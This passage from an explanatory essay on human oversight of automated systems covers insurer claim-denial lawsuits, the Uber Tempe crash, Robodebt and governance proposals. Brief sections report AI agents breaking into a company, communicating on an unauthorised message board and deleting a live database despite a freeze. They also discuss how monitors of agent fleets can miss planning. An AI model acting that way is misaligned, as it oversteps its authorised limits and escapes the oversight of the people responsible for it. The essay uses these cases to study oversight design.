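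The evaluation and discipline records are the most important evidence of how much discretion the reviewers had. UnitedHealth had produced some of these records for medical directors but resisted producing more. Elkins refused to order every employee's disciplinary file, but she considered the coordinators' records directly relevant. Those records could confirm the reported 1 percent target, or show that managers never enforced it.

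Elkins also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and the tool together, we can't tell from the increase which was responsible. The order expressly left open, until later in the case, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The later filings leave that question open. In May the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). In August the two sides argued over a new defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages claims that challenge prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out a theory that members overpaid for their insurance because the price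 included a review by clinicians that they didn't get. On 1 September Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class.

A win for the plaintiffs may reveal little about how often the denials were medically wrong, because a member who paid for a physician's decision and got a computer's could claim to have overpaid even if a physician would have made the same decision.

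### Three hundred thousand denials in a hundred hours

ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors, using a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* repeats the figures. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to keep about 78 doctors busy full-time for the two months.

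The complaint alleges that doctors signed denials in batches, so a doctor could average 1.2 seconds per denial by spending two minutes approving a list of a hundred without opening any file.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits using the process to help pay claims for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna has also argued publicly that the review doesn't deny anybody care because it takes place after treatment, although a patient may still have to pay the bill.

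If PxDx only checks whether a diagnosis is on a list of those that justify a test, Cigna can reasonably argue that a doctor would add nothing by reading each file, because whoever wrote the list has already made the important medical judgement. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing either, and Cigna shouldn't offer it as evidence of an individual decision.

According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed in March 2025 because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate medical need. He did not accept that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" meets that requirement. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's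 doctors did.

Drozd also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case after Cigna submitted a medical officer's affidavit on whether PxDx had denied their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. They were in a difficult position because patients usually can't tell how an insurer reached a decision. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

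By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to certify a class, and the existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet tested the reported figure of 1.2 seconds.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

American states have responded mainly by specifying who must make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

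Several states followed in 2025. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 forbids using an automated system to make a denial, even in part, though insurers may still use one for administrative support.

These laws require a doctor to do more than sign a denial. A doctor who signs a list of a hundred denials without opening a file has not considered the patients' medical histories, so Cigna's alleged practice of approving denials in batches would be hard to defend under the California or Arizona wording. An insurer that worked this way would have to give its doctors more time, change the process or risk a penalty.

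But the laws set no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. California does set deadlines for insurers to answer requests for care, which protect patients from delay. An insurer that meets them without hiring more doctors will give each doctor less time per case. A regulator can check a single record to see whether a doctor signed a denial, but to find out whether she considered the patient's history, it would need to know how long she had the file open, what she read and how many other cases she handled that day.

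The state laws also wouldn't necessarily affect a target like naviHealth's. UnitedHealth says a physician already makes every denial. If so, the company could comply without changing its workflow. The pressure reportedly fell on coordinators, whose job is to approve. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, and state insurance laws generally don't reach employers that pay their workers' health claims themselves, even when an insurer such as Cigna handles the paperwork. Federal regulators told Medicare Advantage plans in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage. That guidance restricts the reason for a denial, but not how a manager evaluates the person who decides whether to refer the case.

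California already forbids health plans to pay claims reviewers according to how many claims they deny. That ban wouldn't help a coordinator whose manager disciplines her for approving extra days, because she isn't paid for denials. A rule against judging reviewers by how closely they follow a prediction would help her. States could also require insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each denial and how many cases they handle in a day. Insurers with electronic claims systems probably have much of this information already.

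## Monitoring: intervening in a system that acts by default

At a furniture wholesaler, small payments go out without approval after half an hour unless the fraud analyst stops them. Suppose an alert about a new bank account appears while she is on the phone, and she sees it 12 minutes later. She spends 8 minutes comparing the account with older invoices, then rings the supplier, who takes 15 minutes to call back. She learns that the payment is fraudulent five minutes after the money has gone.

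A monitor has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. Her intervention works only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. The time to act includes the system's own response, such as the seconds a car takes to brake. If the analyst can't see the bank account, or has no button that stops a payment, one of the steps never finishes and the size of T is irrelevant.

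An organisation can speed up the four steps or lengthen T. If the finance director held payments to new accounts for a day, the analyst would have time for the phone call. A car maker has less control over T, which depends largely on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the monitor's difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when computers were taking over chemical plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

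Lack of practice slows the later steps. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but one who is out of practice repeatedly overshoots and can't easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. She may also know little about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, whereas someone monitoring an automated process may have to take over at once.

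Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

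Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people. The person monitoring it then has no good standard for judging those decisions. She can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time, so she can only check whether the results look acceptable.

Psychologists call inadequate monitoring of a reliable system automation complacency. It differs from automation bias in that the monitor may never see the evidence that something is wrong, because she isn't looking. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice didn't remove it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*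 (2019) draws on their review and earlier studies to note that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails.

Making a system more reliable can improve safety even if its monitor becomes less attentive. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its monitor catches 60 of the failures, so 40 get through. If engineers reduce the failures to 10 and the monitor catches only 2, then 8 get through. The public is much safer, but the company would be wrong to assume that its monitor still catches 60 percent of failures.

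*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role and found that the ironies of automation remained even though speed and reliability had improved.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

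| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
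| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and had to predict her path afresh. Its designers had also not treated pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk as likely, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

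Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the driver when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, so the design relied on the driver when she had the least time to act.

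The alert came too late for any driver to use. It gave Vasquez a fifth of a second, and she needed about a second to turn the wheel after she looked up. But an attentive driver wouldn't have needed an alert. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg and that nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

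That estimate is probably cautious, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, even though a braking car also takes longer to reach the same point. With the braking force that police measured, the car would have stopped from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. Even on this more generous estimate, Vasquez looked up slightly too late.

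Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But complacency is only part of the explanation, because the show began before the car reached a public road and her attention didn't simply fade during a dull drive. Many uneventful trips may have convinced her that watching it was safe, but she still chose to break a rule she knew.

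### One driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier, and the driver took over both jobs. The change also allowed Uber to run more cars. GM's Cruise, a competitor, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Without one, the driver also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet. Having drivers work alone might have been defensible if Uber had checked how well they coped, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing cameras.

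Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Managers usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they kept records only of checks that found one, so nobody can say whether the 18 were most of the offenders or a small fraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

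### Causes and charges

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent their complacency. It also listed two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

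Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk (2019) gave no reasons in her letter. She returned the driver's case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the driver would or should have seen, and when. She didn't mention what Uber's managers could have seen on their own cameras.

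Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (*Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, NHPR, 2023).

The two outcomes don't strictly contradict each other. The NTSB looks for causes to prevent further crashes and doesn't assign blame. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, which is easier with a driver on video than with a series of management decisions. Polk may have had such reasons, but she didn't give them. A civil jury, by contrast, can divide fault by percentage, as one in Florida did between Tesla and a driver in 2025.

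Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. It is fair to hold her responsible for watching the show. But she had no control over the late alert, the suppressed braking, the missing second person or the unwatched video, and nobody was held responsible for those in a criminal court.

### Checking a sample afterwards

If Uber had regularly reviewed its drivers' footage, it would have been monitoring after the fact. Reviewing a video can't change the trip it shows, but it can prevent failures on later trips. If a driver uses her phone on one trip in five, a supervisor who reviews ten random trips has an 89 percent chance of catching her at least once.

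Rarer problems need larger samples. If a share p of cases contains an error, each random case is free of error with probability 1 − p, and all n cases in a sample are free of error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.5 percent and a sample of 100, that is about 39 percent. This assumes that the checker recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 40 percent of them, the effective rate falls to 0.2 percent:

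| Cases sampled | Chance of finding an error if she recognises all | If she recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 18% |
| 300 | 78% | 45% |
| 600 | 95% | 70% |
| 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 decisions is weak reassurance. Even if the checker catches every error, a system that gets almost 3 percent of decisions wrong would produce an error-free sample about 5 percent of the time.

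Suppose the wholesaler makes 4,000 small payments a week and its auditor checks 100 at random every Friday. The fraudster who posed as the timber supplier received four of those payments in one week, so her sample had about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. If she had checked every payment to a recently changed account instead, she would have seen all four. Targeted checks work better for dangers she already knows about, but a random sample can reveal ones she hasn't thought of.

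Sampling is most useful when one error reveals many others. If the benefits office finds one claimant whose back pay the software counted as monthly income, it can change the rule, search old files for similar lump sums and repay everyone affected. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight, which uses results from many cases to prevent future harm. But repaying a claimant doesn't undo the loss of her flat, and the wholesaler may never recover its money. When the first error can kill someone, sampling is useful mainly for catching warning signs, such as a driver using a phone.

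### Watching a fleet of agents

A person can try to follow what one AI agent does, but following many at once is harder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised.

One person would need 97 hours to read about 70,000 messages at five seconds each. Checking each of 1,200 agents for a minute would take 20 hours, and the first agent could take many actions unobserved before its next check. Giving every agent an alarm would not be enough either. If each agent set off one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the monitor would have to deal with one every 24 seconds on average.

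Sampling works well at this scale because the sample size needed depends on how common the problem is and hardly at all on the total number of messages. If 0.5 percent of 70,000 messages showed agents planning something forbidden, a random sample of 600 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A person could read all 600 in 50 minutes, at five seconds each. But if only one message revealed the plan, the chance of finding it would be less than 1 percent. The sample also has to come from every channel the agents use, so the monitor has to know about all of them, including any message boards.

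Companies can have another AI model read everything and pass suspicious messages to a person. Ghanem warns that a checker built on the same model as the agents, or trained on similar data, may miss the same things. He proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agents' own faults by its miss rate on independently planted faults. If a checker misses 30 percent of the agents' own faults but only 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test using only planted faults would understate its miss rate on the agents' faults by a factor of three. Ghanem presents shared failure across building, defending and testing software as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly for all three.

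A human monitor can probably do more by watching for patterns across the fleet. If fifty agents contacted the same outside address within ten minutes, that would deserve attention even if each request looked harmless. The company could then pause outside connections automatically to give her time to find out why. That would lengthen T, but only for harms that depend on those connections.

### Giving the monitor a chance

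An alert has to leave time for all the steps that follow it. The Volvo's factory-fitted warning system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, according to Volvo's simulation, but Uber's software deactivated it in autonomous mode. Uber and Volvo believed the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Earlier alerts usually mean more false ones, so designers can't just make them as early as possible. Bainbridge also cautions that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse an operator. An alert should identify the problem, because otherwise the operator will spend much of the time it saved working out what is wrong.

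Rotation keeps monitors from having to concentrate for too long. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours of driving per shift, with a required break after two. Two hours is still four times the limit in the vigilance experiments, though a driver in traffic has more to look at than someone watching a nearly static display. Uber also brought back the second person and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. If it had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last glance, she would have had about three seconds left. The system would probably have been more useful earlier, because it also sends a report to a supervisor, and she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes.

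Monitors also need to practise taking over. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't feasible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general ways of diagnosing and containing faults. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since they give operators so little practice. A company that runs AI agents could hold unannounced drills in which the monitor has to find and stop a misbehaving agent, then compare how long she takes with how long the agent would need to do damage.

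Some failures happen too quickly for a person to respond in time, however much practice they have had. Bainbridge accepts a manual shutdown if the operator can safely leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response. She concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

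The Tempe crash had become a failure of the second kind by the time Uber's software predicted the collision. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with Volvo's emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber later solved the radar problem, kept Volvo's braking active and stopped suppressing its own system's braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

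Stopping a system is not always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, and an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Engineers therefore have to design a safe state in advance, for example by having the agent keep the old database until the new one is complete. Stopping one agent may also achieve little if others sharing the task carry on.

A person still needs the power to stop everything, because the automatic checks may themselves be faulty or compromised. Ghanem lists this last-resort authority among the few functions that must stay with people. Uber's new rules let any employee report a safety concern and request that testing stop. Such a request is useful when a problem develops over weeks, but in an emergency the wait for an answer counts against T.

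The fraud analyst may hesitate to use her stop button if her manager reprimands her for every genuine payment she holds up. She will then wait until she is nearly certain, and the payment may go through before she acts. The wholesaler would do better to let her stop a payment on suspicion, review her reasons the next day and accept that some suppliers will be paid a day late.

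## Governance: who decides whether and how the system runs

The finance director, not the fraud analyst, decides whether the analyst may stop payments on suspicion. Decisions like this, made before a reviewer or monitor starts work, determine most of what either can achieve.

The table lists seven such decisions, as a large public body like the benefits office might divide them up.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Record it leaves |
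|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what the system is for, and what it must never do | Minister, board or head of the agency | Business case or Cabinet submission |
| Error thresholds: how many wrong decisions are tolerable, and which kind is worse | Project team, often by keeping the provider's settings | Test report, contract or settings file |
| Approval: which actions wait for a person | Operations manager | Approval limits and the log of changes to them |
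| Staffing: how many reviewers and monitors, with how much time and what targets | Finance department and line managers | Budget, rota and performance targets |
| Appeals: how affected people can object, and who looks again | Legislators and the agency's lawyers | Decision letters and appeal results |
| Remaining risk: which known failures the agency will live with | A senior executive | Signed entry in a risk register |
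| Stop rule: what result makes the agency switch the system off, and who does it | The accountable owner, if anybody | Written threshold, and a log of drills and halts |

Different people make these decisions, sometimes years apart, and one decision can undo another. The head of the benefits office might approve the software because caseworkers will check every benefit cut, and the finance department might later halve the caseworkers' time to save money. The approval would still stand, even though caseworkers no longer had time for the checks that justified it. Ghanem proposes that the accountable owner set the thresholds, and that every extension of the system's powers be recorded with the name of the person who made it. If an office can't produce a record of a decision, the decision was probably a default, such as an error setting that came with the software.

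The stop rule is easy to leave out because nobody needs it on launch day. To be usable, it needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the benefits office accepts that 5 percent of proposed cuts are wrong. Each month it checks a random 300 against payslips and suspends the software if at least 24 are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 5 percent, the office would suspend the software needlessly about once every five years. If the rate doubled, the office would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the problem in the first month. The office should set the threshold before launch, because the people responsible for switching the system off may later have savings targets and reputations that depend on keeping it running.

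### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used automated data matching to claim back welfare payments in a scheme known as Robodebt. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the department checked those reports against annual figures from the tax office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, it averaged the year's total to estimate each fortnight's earnings.

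Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
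|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit the average would allow | None | A$400 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$200 |

One woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and spends the other half on benefit with no earnings. She owes nothing, but the software averages her income over the whole year and calculates a debt of A$2,600 for her 13 fortnights on benefit. A second woman also spends half the year on benefit, but she earns her A$1,000 a fortnight during that half and hides it. The department has overpaid her by A$5,850, but because her annual income is also A$13,000, the software calculates the same A$2,600 debt. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

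Before the scheme, a compliance officer looked into a mismatch like this and could ask the employer for payroll records. In 2016 the department rolled out an online system that shifted this work to the recipient. The department asked her to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, for years as far back as 2010–11. If she didn't answer, or no longer had her payslips, the software used the average.

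By Christmas 2016 the department had gone from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. If each notice had taken an hour to check, the department would have needed more than 500 full-time officers for that task alone. The scheme could run at that scale only because nobody checked the notices. Adding a quick approval at the end would have changed little, because the officer, like the benefits caseworker, would have seen only the software's figure.

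The method was also unlawful, and officials had reason to know it before the scheme began. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. In February 2015 officials put the idea to two ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, in an Executive Minute, according to the official inquiry's report, as reproduced in part by the blog North Coast Voices. They warned in the minute that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards omitted the warning.

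More warnings came once the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The appeals were not tied to what the table calls a stop rule. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but Social Services never had the draft finalised.

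The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In *Fearful and forceless*, Jones puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and its harshest findings concerned senior figures. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the warning about legislation and did not ask why it had disappeared. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him.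 The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she learned that averaging might be illegal.

The inquiry referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. The NACC said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction anyway, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It changed course and began an investigation in April 2025, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

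NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether they did their jobs properly. ACOSS (2026), a welfare advocacy body, noted the finding on those four with dismay.

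The NACC referred neither Withnell nor Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not accept their key admissions as evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses before an anti-corruption commission must answer its questions, and in return prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. This lets the public learn more about what happened but makes a conviction less likely.

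The public service's disciplinary process reached more people. By June 2024 it had found seven current or former officials in breach of their obligations, and seven cases were still open. The final total that September was twelve officials in breach, including Campbell. Sanctions ranged from a reprimand to demotion, but could not be imposed on anyone who had already left the public service.

By Bovens's definition of accountability, Australia did well at making officials explain themselves, though late, and poorly at imposing consequences. Both corruption findings concern false information given to people who could check the scheme, so another check inside government might have failed in the same way. The Royal Commission proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government had not set one up by June 2024, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue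 Robodebt referrals*. In March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

### Green's two stages

Green wants an agency to defend its system in public before anyone uses it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions.

One governance question is whether to use an algorithm in the decision at all. Some uses may be unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green cites campaigns to ban facial recognition and predictive policing on that ground. For other uses, he considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

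| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

The report must also explain how people will work with the algorithm and give evidence that they can. Developers first test how lay people work with it in a lab, then test the practitioners who would use it. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that decisions improve and that staff can oversee the algorithm as expected. After launch, the agency keeps collecting data, for instance on whether overrides differ by race. For the benefits office, such tests could provide the two figures it lacks: the share of errors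 its caseworkers catch and the share of correct cuts they refuse.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green models this stage on existing law. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology, which the council can give only after a public report and an open meeting. American federal agencies already publish draft regulations, take comments and justify the final version in response, and courts often check whether the agencies took the comments seriously.

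Robodebt would have had trouble at the first stage. Working out a debt takes little discretion, because the law supplies a formula, but income averaging was unreliable. Testing it on a few hundred old files with payslips attached would have revealed the false debts. That puts the scheme in the top left of the table. The software could perhaps have flagged mismatches and left officers to collect the payslips, which is close to how the department worked before.

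Cost is one objection, since a small agency can't run experiments on every spreadsheet. Green would apply the process only when the stakes are high enough, and he points out that developers can run quick online tests with lay people. Agencies that buy the same software could share some of the results, but not all, because how staff respond to an algorithm depends on local details such as their workload.

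Delay does harm when the new system is better than the old one. If software would spare 500 claimants a year a wrong decision, a six-month review means 250 claimants receive wrong decisions that the software would have prevented. During the review, the agency can run the software alongside the existing process without acting on its results, and compare the two to produce the evidence the review needs. The delay also has to be weighed against the time it takes to stop a bad system, which for Robodebt was more than four years.

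Political capture is harder to answer. A council majority that wants to spend less on welfare may approve a harsh system, and vendors can lobby councillors as well as officials. Elected ministers approved Robodebt, but they did so in private and on the basis of a misleading proposal. If the department had had to publish its claim that the plan needed no new law, welfare lawyers could have replied with the text of the statute. Publication gives opponents a chance to expose a false claim, but if the majority knows the claim is false and votes for the system anyway, only a court or a prohibition in legislation can stop it. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge.

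His proposal would also change whom people blame for failures. He argues that leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be allowed to blame the staff for inadequate oversight.

### Limits set in advance for agents

An agency can evaluate benefits software before launch because it knows what the software will do with a file. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the people who approve it have to decide what it may do without knowing what it will try to do.

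Ghanem handles this with an action envelope, a class of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance. Every action in it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The agent takes these actions immediately, and people audit them afterwards. It may not take any other action without approval, even an urgent one. For example, a security agent might block a suspicious internet address on its own, as long as the block expires automatically.

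Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a backup, then separated test data from live data and made actions easier to undo. These changes protect the user even when the agent ignores instructions.

Governance can also make an action reversible that wasn't, as the furniture wholesaler would by holding payments to new accounts for a day.

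A reversibility test assesses one action at a time, so it can miss harms that build up over many actions. The main example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026) is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings that clash with existing commitments. Each refusal is reasonable and could fall well within an action envelope. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the refusals have gone to students who needed supervision.

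The paper's remedy is a written "normative agenda", which the agent's principal (the person it acts for) draws up before the agent starts work. It lists the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the triggers for handing a decision back to a person. The research leader needn't foresee everything, because she can revise the agenda later. She does so when she reads the week's refusals and finds that she never wrote down that students come first.

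This arrangement also helps determine who answers for what. If she left out something her role obviously required, or never read the logs, she is at fault. If she set sensible limits and the agent didn't keep to them, the provider has to answer for it. If everyone does their part and harm still follows, the paper holds that she owes the people affected an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. It calls this strict moral answerability.

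An angry public may not accept the distinction, even though it makes sense philosophically. In Awad and colleagues' crash experiments, people often blamed humans more than machines for the same mistakes, and someone who steps forward to explain a failure is easy to blame for it. The paper acknowledges two other weaknesses. Agendas and inspection records can end up satisfying a regulator without changing anything, and an unsupported principal will fail even if the software is sound. Where an agent cannot meet the paper's requirements for a high-risk use, it recommends waiting.

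### What a named owner needs

Naming one accountable owner can address the problem of many hands by settling whose job it was to act, but only if that person is able to act.

Suppose the benefits office appoints an "AI lead" and announces that she is accountable for the software. The operations director still limits caseworkers to ten seconds per file, the finance department controls the budget, and the contract lets the office suspend the software only with 90 days' notice. When her monthly sample shows that 10 percent of the benefit cuts are wrong, she can do little more than write a memo. When a newspaper finds claimants whose benefits were wrongly cut, the office refers the reporter to her. Like the caseworker, she is a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

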